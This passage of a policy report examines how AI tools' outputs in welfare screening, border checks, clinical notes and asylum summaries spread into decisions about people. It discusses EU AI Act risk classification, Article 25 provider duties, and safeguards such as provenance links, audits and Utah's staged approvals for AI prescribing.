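But when the city used the new version on all incoming applications between June and August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project.

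Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the score needed for an investigation too low, which would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Abandoning the model still left bias in the process, because caseworkers had previously investigated women without cause more often than men. The model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers over the same period.

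Still, Amsterdam found the problem because it measured wrongful flags under real conditions. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Border checks, probation files and number plates

In its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the European Commission treats border software as high-risk if it flags an individual but not if it flags a vehicle, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. If software flags a minibus and guards question its eight passengers for an hour, the passengers lose as much time as if the software had flagged each of them by name.

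This distinction depends on what the software evaluates, not on what happens to people afterwards. It makes sense for a scanner that detects hidden compartments, because the scanner doesn't evaluate people, but less sense for software that analyzes where a private car has been, since that is mostly a record of where its owner has been. If guards routinely check the passengers of flagged vehicles, the provider can also foresee that a flag will lead to those checks.

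The European Commission takes a similar approach to company loans. Software that assesses a company's creditworthiness is not high-risk, even when the lender also assesses the owner who backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still be harmed by a mistake in the software's assessment.

The draft also exempts software that pre-sorts a probation file. This is easy to defend if the software sorts documents by date or into fixed categories. But if it moves records of three missed appointments to the front of an 80-page file and leaves a completed treatment course on page 70, an officer with ten minutes may read only about the missed appointments. In the draft's visa-office example, filing software loses its exemption if it ranks documents, and the same limit should apply to probation software.

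The European Commission acknowledges that risks from number-plate data may arise at a later stage. A camera that reads plates only produces a list of cars, times and places, but police could later use the list to decide whom to stop. Regulators can classify the second system separately if police use AI for that decision, but if an officer searches the list by hand, there is no second AI system to classify, although the consequences for the driver may be the same.

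Of these examples, only the flag on an individual traveler is clearly classified according to its effect on people. Scoring individual welfare applicants, as Amsterdam did, would probably also be high-risk, partly because the filter can't exempt a system that profiles people. But a ranking that doesn't identify or evaluate individuals can fall outside the high-risk tier no matter how much it affects who gets attention. Such a ranking is also unlikely to count as a decision, as the SCHUFA score did, because it doesn't lead to a refusal.

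A ranking matters more when staff can handle fewer of the cases on it. If guards have time to inspect every vehicle, a flag changes only the order of the inspections, but if they can inspect one in 50, the flag largely determines which ones they inspect. The same flag therefore matters more when an agency cuts its staff.

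## Safeguards when outputs or tools are put to new uses

The effect of an AI output depends on who reads it, what else they can check and how much time they have, all of which can change after the tool is assigned a risk tier. Safeguards can apply before anyone uses the tool, when its output enters a record, when someone reuses that output, or after officials make their decisions. There is little direct evidence on most of these safeguards, so the case for them rests largely on reasoning about how they would work.

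### Mapping where an output will go

Before an organization starts using a tool, it can list the decisions that the outputs are likely to reach and set the tier by the most serious of them. Part of the list for the knee patient's clinic might look like this:

| Reader of the note | What they decide | What else they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at the next visit | Treatment | The patient |
| Surgeon | Whether to operate | The patient and a scan |
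| Insurer's claims handler | Whether to pay | Usually nothing |

The last column matters too, because if the clinic ranked decisions only by seriousness, it would focus on the surgeon's letter and might overlook the claims handler, who is much less likely to catch an error.

The deployer has to do most of the work of listing who will read an AI tool's output, because the provider rarely knows. No deployer can foresee every reader, so the list should probably include only those who receive the output routinely. An organization also has a motive to leave out readers who would put its tool in a higher risk tier. Nobody appears to have tested whether such lists prevent harm.

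The list should include software that depends on the output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital with four linked AI systems. The first estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications after surgery. The second uses that estimate when suggesting anesthetic doses, and the third, a ward alarm, uses it to set how far vital signs can worsen before it alerts staff. The fourth uses the alarm's output to help allocate beds.

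The maker of the risk tool then releases a planned update that makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably needs no new legal assessment. But the other makers tested their systems with the old ratings, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A hospital with a map of the links between these systems would know to retest the alarm before installing the update.

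### Limiting a tool's purpose by contract or design

A provider can forbid high-risk uses in its contract. This gives careful customers a clear rule, but the provider may not know when a customer breaks it. Schnurr notes that companies offering general-purpose AI to many customers through a programming interface may find it impossible to monitor every use. A contract also binds only the parties to it. If the clinic promises the maker of its scribe that it will use notes only for care, that promise does not bind the insurer.

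Organizations that regularly exchange records could make their own agreements. The clinic and the insurer, for example, might agree that a claims handler will ask the clinic before refusing a claim because something is missing from an AI-drafted letter. That would have helped the knee patient, but the insurer would have to accept extra work.

Technical limits depend less on people remembering a rule. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, has built hard stops into its system to prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. Outside testers still found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards substantially reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users.

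An AI scribe could similarly refuse to answer when a doctor asks what the consultation missed. But a limit on the tool doesn't stop anyone from copying its text into another system. If the limits are too strict, staff may also switch to a general chatbot without them.

### When a new use makes somebody the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The rule covers systems not previously classified as high-risk, including general-purpose assistants. It should also cover systems exempted by the filter. If an asylum office reconfigured an exempt summarizing tool to judge whether applicants were telling the truth, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

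The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the Act's July 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. An office that ignores the ban therefore takes on the provider's duties without access to what the original provider knows about the tool's failures. This gives the office a good reason to respect the ban, but if it doesn't, the people it assesses are worse off. Schnurr says it is unclear what form the ban must take and whether the original provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

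Reusing only an output probably doesn't trigger Article 25(1)(c), because the article refers to changing the purpose of a system. For example, the benefits office that receives a charity's AI-written interview notes uses them for a new purpose, but it has never run the charity's tool. If the office summarizes the notes with its own software, the Act classifies that software by its own intended purpose.

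The distinction between reusing an output and changing a system's purpose is harder to apply when one organization does both. Suppose a council uses AI to write minutes of team meetings. If an official later consults old minutes when deciding on a family's benefits, the council has reused an output. If the council starts running the same tool in benefit interviews and asks it who seems eligible, it has changed the system's purpose. A sensible test is whether somebody runs the tool for the new purpose or only reads what it has already produced.

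Even that test doesn't settle some common uses. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The human resources team still ranks job applicants itself, but some employees use the assistant to summarize CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. At a university, teachers use it to write sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them by hand. Schnurr considers it unclear whether either organization becomes a provider. A low threshold could turn many employers and universities into providers, which Schnurr thinks might conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate rules. (Schnurr wrote for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

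But a high threshold would let serious uses develop without anyone taking responsibility. In the university, one wrong sample solution could lower the mark of every student who answered correctly. Schnurr wants official guidance on cases where employees gradually make a habit of using a tool for high-risk purposes without their employer ever deciding on it. Under one possible rule, an employer would count as changing the tool's purpose once it knows about the habit and relies on it, for example by cutting the time allowed for each application from ten minutes to three because staff now read summaries.

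The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among those the Commission planned for 2026. In its May draft on classification, the Commission said it was still preparing them, and it does not appear to have published them by early December.

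### Keeping a trail back to the source

Provenance is a record of where a statement came from. A record system could log that AI wrote the words "physiotherapy discussed" in the knee patient's note, that the doctor left them unchanged, and that they summarize a passage four minutes into the recording. If a claims handler asked about them, the clinic could check that passage and find that the patient had finished eight weeks of treatment.

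Linking a sentence in an AI scribe's note to the recording works only if the scribe's maker creates the link, the record system preserves it and the clinic keeps the recording. The link must also survive when somebody copies the sentence into a letter or software turns it into a code. California already requires police to keep the first draft of an AI-written report. Such a draft shows what a person changed, but only the recording can show what both the AI and the person left out.

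Adding this kind of evidence trail does not necessarily put a tool in a higher risk tier. The European Commission lists software that links a finished decision's conclusions to the evidence as an example of a tool that only improves completed human work.

Labels are easy to add, but readers may learn to ignore them. In a hospital where most doctors use AI scribes, a general "AI-assisted" label might appear on so many notes that it would hardly help readers decide which to check. A rarer and more specific warning, such as "the doctor has not confirmed this dose", would probably work better.

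Readers may ignore links to sources too, as people did in the research on reviewers. But even rarely used links can be valuable, because a patient, lawyer or auditor may need to trace one disputed sentence, and without a link they might have to search an hour of audio.

Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping recordings. A consultation may include remarks about a relative's drinking or a patient's immigration status that the doctor properly leaves out of the note. If the clinic keeps the audio, police, insurers or an opponent in a lawsuit may ask for it. Recordings kept as a safeguard could then be put to new uses themselves. Some patients might also speak less freely.

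Storing audio is usually cheap. At 32 kilobits per second, a 15-minute consultation takes up 3.6 megabytes, so 100,000 of them need 360 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. An hour of police video at 2 megabits per second needs 900 megabytes, 250 times as much as one consultation. For audio, most of the cost would come from keeping the files secure, answering requests for them and deleting them on time.

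A reasonable compromise is to keep a recording until the deadline for challenging the decisions likely to rely on it has passed, and to open it only for disputes and audits. One hospital network keeps its recordings for 30 days, which would often be too short. Keeping recordings forever would be hard to justify for most consultations.

### Checking the source and correcting the record

The organization making a decision can require its staff to consult the source for the facts that decide the case. Britain already requires asylum officials to read all the evidence, and Norris told Parliament that the quality assurance framework includes a question about whether they considered every document submitted. But an official could honestly answer yes and still have taken a decisive fact from the AI summary.

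A narrower rule would be easier to check. For each fact that decides a refusal, the official would open the transcript and cite the passage. If a refusal depended on four facts and each took three minutes to check, this would add 12 minutes, about half of the 23 minutes that the Home Office's tool saved in its pilot. An agency that had already cut staff to match the full savings would struggle to apply the rule.

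The rule also wouldn't reveal a fact missing from the summary. An official about to refuse someone therefore needs to look for evidence in the person's favor as well, which usually means reading the full source.

Another way to find missing facts is to show the summary to the person it describes. An asylum office could send applicants the summary in their own language before deciding and ask what is wrong or missing. If an applicant disputes the summary, the recording or transcript could often settle the matter. The office should keep the correction beside the original text and send it to everyone who received the original, so it needs to know who they are.

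People can't correct a summary if they don't know it exists. Alsherif and Deen report that neither of the Home Office's asylum tools appears in the government's public register of algorithmic tools. Eichler reports that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers and then recommended that the government require transparency reporting.

Some applicants will be too frightened to contradict an official, or won't know which details matter legally, so they will need advice. An agency also can't show every record to the person it describes. For example, showing a stepfather a social worker's note that a child is afraid of him could put the child in danger.

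### Tracing decisions back to errors

An auditor can start with a sample of decisions and work backward. For each decision, the auditor lists the facts that determined it, finds where each fact entered the file, and compares it with the original recording or document. If a fact is wrong, the auditor asks whether the decision would have been different without the error. Sorin and Klang propose following notes forward from the visit, which gives a fuller picture of how errors spread, but starting from decisions takes less work if the main aim is to find errors that changed someone's treatment or payment.

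This method misses people for whom nobody made a decision, such as a child whose remark never led to an investigation. An audit should therefore include some notes that led to no action.

The sample may have to be large. If errors change a proportion *p* of decisions, the number of decisions an auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

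That is about 300 decisions if errors change one in 100, and about 3,000 if they change one in 1,000. These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every error. A small clinic would have to pool its results with other clinics. When an error passes from a clinic to an insurer, the auditor also needs access to both organizations' records, and both may be reluctant to give it.

Checking a tool once before use isn't enough. Specialists removed faulty summaries from the Home Office's pilot, yet half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information, according to an investigation by the news service Context, described in Byline Times (2025). This suggests that the specialists missed some errors, though it doesn't mean that half of the summaries were wrong.

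Norris said the Home Office was setting out the same approach to evaluation and feedback for this tool as for its policy search tool, which has an inbox for reporting errors. Feedback helps find new kinds of error, but a random audit is a much better way to measure how common errors are.

An organization should also reassess a tool's tier when its function, users or readers change. An AI scribe might start suggesting billing codes, a tool tested by family doctors might be given to social workers, or an insurer might begin receiving notes automatically. The provider knows about new functions and the deployer usually knows about new users and readers, so each has to tell the other. Schnurr notes that the AI Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider.

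Growing reliance has no clear starting date, so scheduled reviews are needed as well. Schnurr suggests that regulators could consider reassessing high-risk systems periodically to see whether many small updates add up to a substantial change, but warns that this would add to the cost of compliance. The same approach could work for changes in how people use a tool. If officials opened the transcript before 90% of refusals in January but only 50% in December, that drop should trigger a new assessment even if the software is unchanged. The log would not show whether officials read the transcript after opening it.

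### Utah's staged approvals

Utah's prescribing pilots take a different approach, giving an AI more independence as evidence about it accumulates. The state can temporarily waive certain rules for a company by agreement. Its October 2026 agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne, lasts 12 months from launch. The waiver covers only the service described in the company's proposal and is not an endorsement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

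Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the AI's prescriptions in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

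Doctronic's earlier pilot covers only renewals of drugs a clinician has already prescribed. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that about 10% are reviewed at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and the company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems, as Drug Topics (2026) reports.

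The EU's filter, by contrast, lets a provider exempt a tool before anyone has measured how it performs in use. Utah's stages also seem to restrain the company in practice. About three months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, and a licensed practitioner was authorizing every request. The state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

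The stages are better at catching common errors than rare ones. In another Utah pilot, for renewing mental-health prescriptions, the AI must agree with human reviewers in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and then in 99% of the next 1,000, according to DevStyler. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of no such error occurring would be 78% in the first 250 cases and 29% across all 1,250. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the AI's answer first.

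An asylum office could use similar stages for a summarizing tool. At first, officials would decide each claim from the transcript alone, then read the summary and note anything in it that would have changed their decision. If the office found few such cases, it could let officials read the summary before deciding. According to the barristers' opinion on the Home Office's tools, as quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, the department may have a heightened duty to investigate the tools' performance and impact before using them on asylum claims. Introducing the tools in stages could also help it meet that duty.

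Utah negotiates each agreement with one company about one service. No regulator could do this for every program that drafts a note, so staged approval makes sense mainly for tools whose outputs have the most influence.

### Would every office tool become high-risk?

One objection to setting risk tiers by downstream effect is that almost any office tool can affect a serious decision. An email program might hide a message about a court date, and a spellchecker might change a drug's name. Applying all the requirements for high-risk systems to every such tool would be expensive and mostly pointless.

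Graded duties would avoid most of this. In the scheme below, each level keeps the duties of the level above it, unless the output reaches nobody else.

| How others use the output | Example | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else uses it | A summary of one's own reading | None |
| It enters a record about a person | A note of a home visit | Mark AI-written text and keep the source for a set period |
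| A decision-maker relies on it but also reads the source | A case summary read with the transcript | Measure errors and omissions, audit decisions, and let the person correct the text |
| A decision-maker usually reads nothing else, or the output ranks or evaluates people | The claims handler's half page | The full high-risk duties |

This scheme would generally impose no duties for spellcheckers and calendars, because they don't write statements about people. For tools that do, the provider would have to build in the ability to mark text and link it to a source. The deployer would choose the level, since it knows how its staff use the output, and would have to choose again when that use changed.

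The safeguards still take significant time. Suppose a council produces 20,000 AI notes a year and saves ten minutes on each, or about 3,300 hours in total. At the third level, it audits 300 decisions at half an hour each, which takes 150 hours. If people dispute 2% of the notes and each dispute takes half an hour, that adds 200 hours. Together, the audits and disputes take up about a tenth of the time saved, not counting the work of setting up the system.

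A charity with 200 notes a year saves only 33 hours, too few to cover an audit of that size. Its vendor or a public body would need to run a shared audit. Otherwise, graded duties would push small organizations to give up useful tools or use them without telling anyone.

People would also argue about the boundary between the last two levels. An employer could avoid the full duties by claiming that its recruiters always read the applications when they read only the summaries. Logs and surprise checks would help, though they add expense and increase the surveillance of staff. Even so, arguing about what recruiters read is more useful than arguing about whether summarizing is "preparatory", because the risk depends on what they read.

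### Applying the safeguards to one asylum summary

Suppose an asylum office in the EU interviews the man whose brother had a visit from the police. Its AI tool, which is exempt because it produces "neutral summaries", writes this:

> Police came to the brother's shop in March because of political leaflets. The applicant hid at his aunt's home for three weeks. He then spent two nights at home, where nobody came for him, before leaving the country.

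The man had only guessed about the leaflets, and he had said he stayed with his aunt, not that he hid there. The summary also omits his cousin's report that the police returned in April. Finally, suppose that in this version the man said of those two nights that "somebody came", but the transcript says "nobody came".

| What goes wrong | Safeguard most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The summary presents his guess about the leaflets as a fact | A link to the transcript, where he says "I think" |
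| A refusal letter quotes "hid" as the applicant's own word | A mark showing that AI wrote it |
| The summary omits the cousin's report | The applicant's review of the summary |
| The transcript says "nobody came" | The applicant's review, confirmed by the recording |
| An official asks the tool whether the man is credible | A technical block on such questions |
| An official handling the brother's claim receives the summary without the transcript | A map of likely readers |
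| The tool often omits what relatives have reported | An audit of decisions across many cases |

If the office regularly asked the tool about credibility, Article 25(1)(c) would probably make the office the provider of a high-risk system. Using the summary in the brother's case probably wouldn't have that effect, because the office would only be reusing text the tool had already written.

Several checks could easily miss the mistake about "nobody came". An official who follows the link or reads the whole transcript finds the same words. The man could correct the transcript if the office showed it to him, but he would have to notice one wrong word in perhaps 50 pages. He is more likely to notice it in a three-sentence summary. If he doesn't, an audit of the recording might find the error, but probably only after a refusal, so the office would also need a way to reopen his case.
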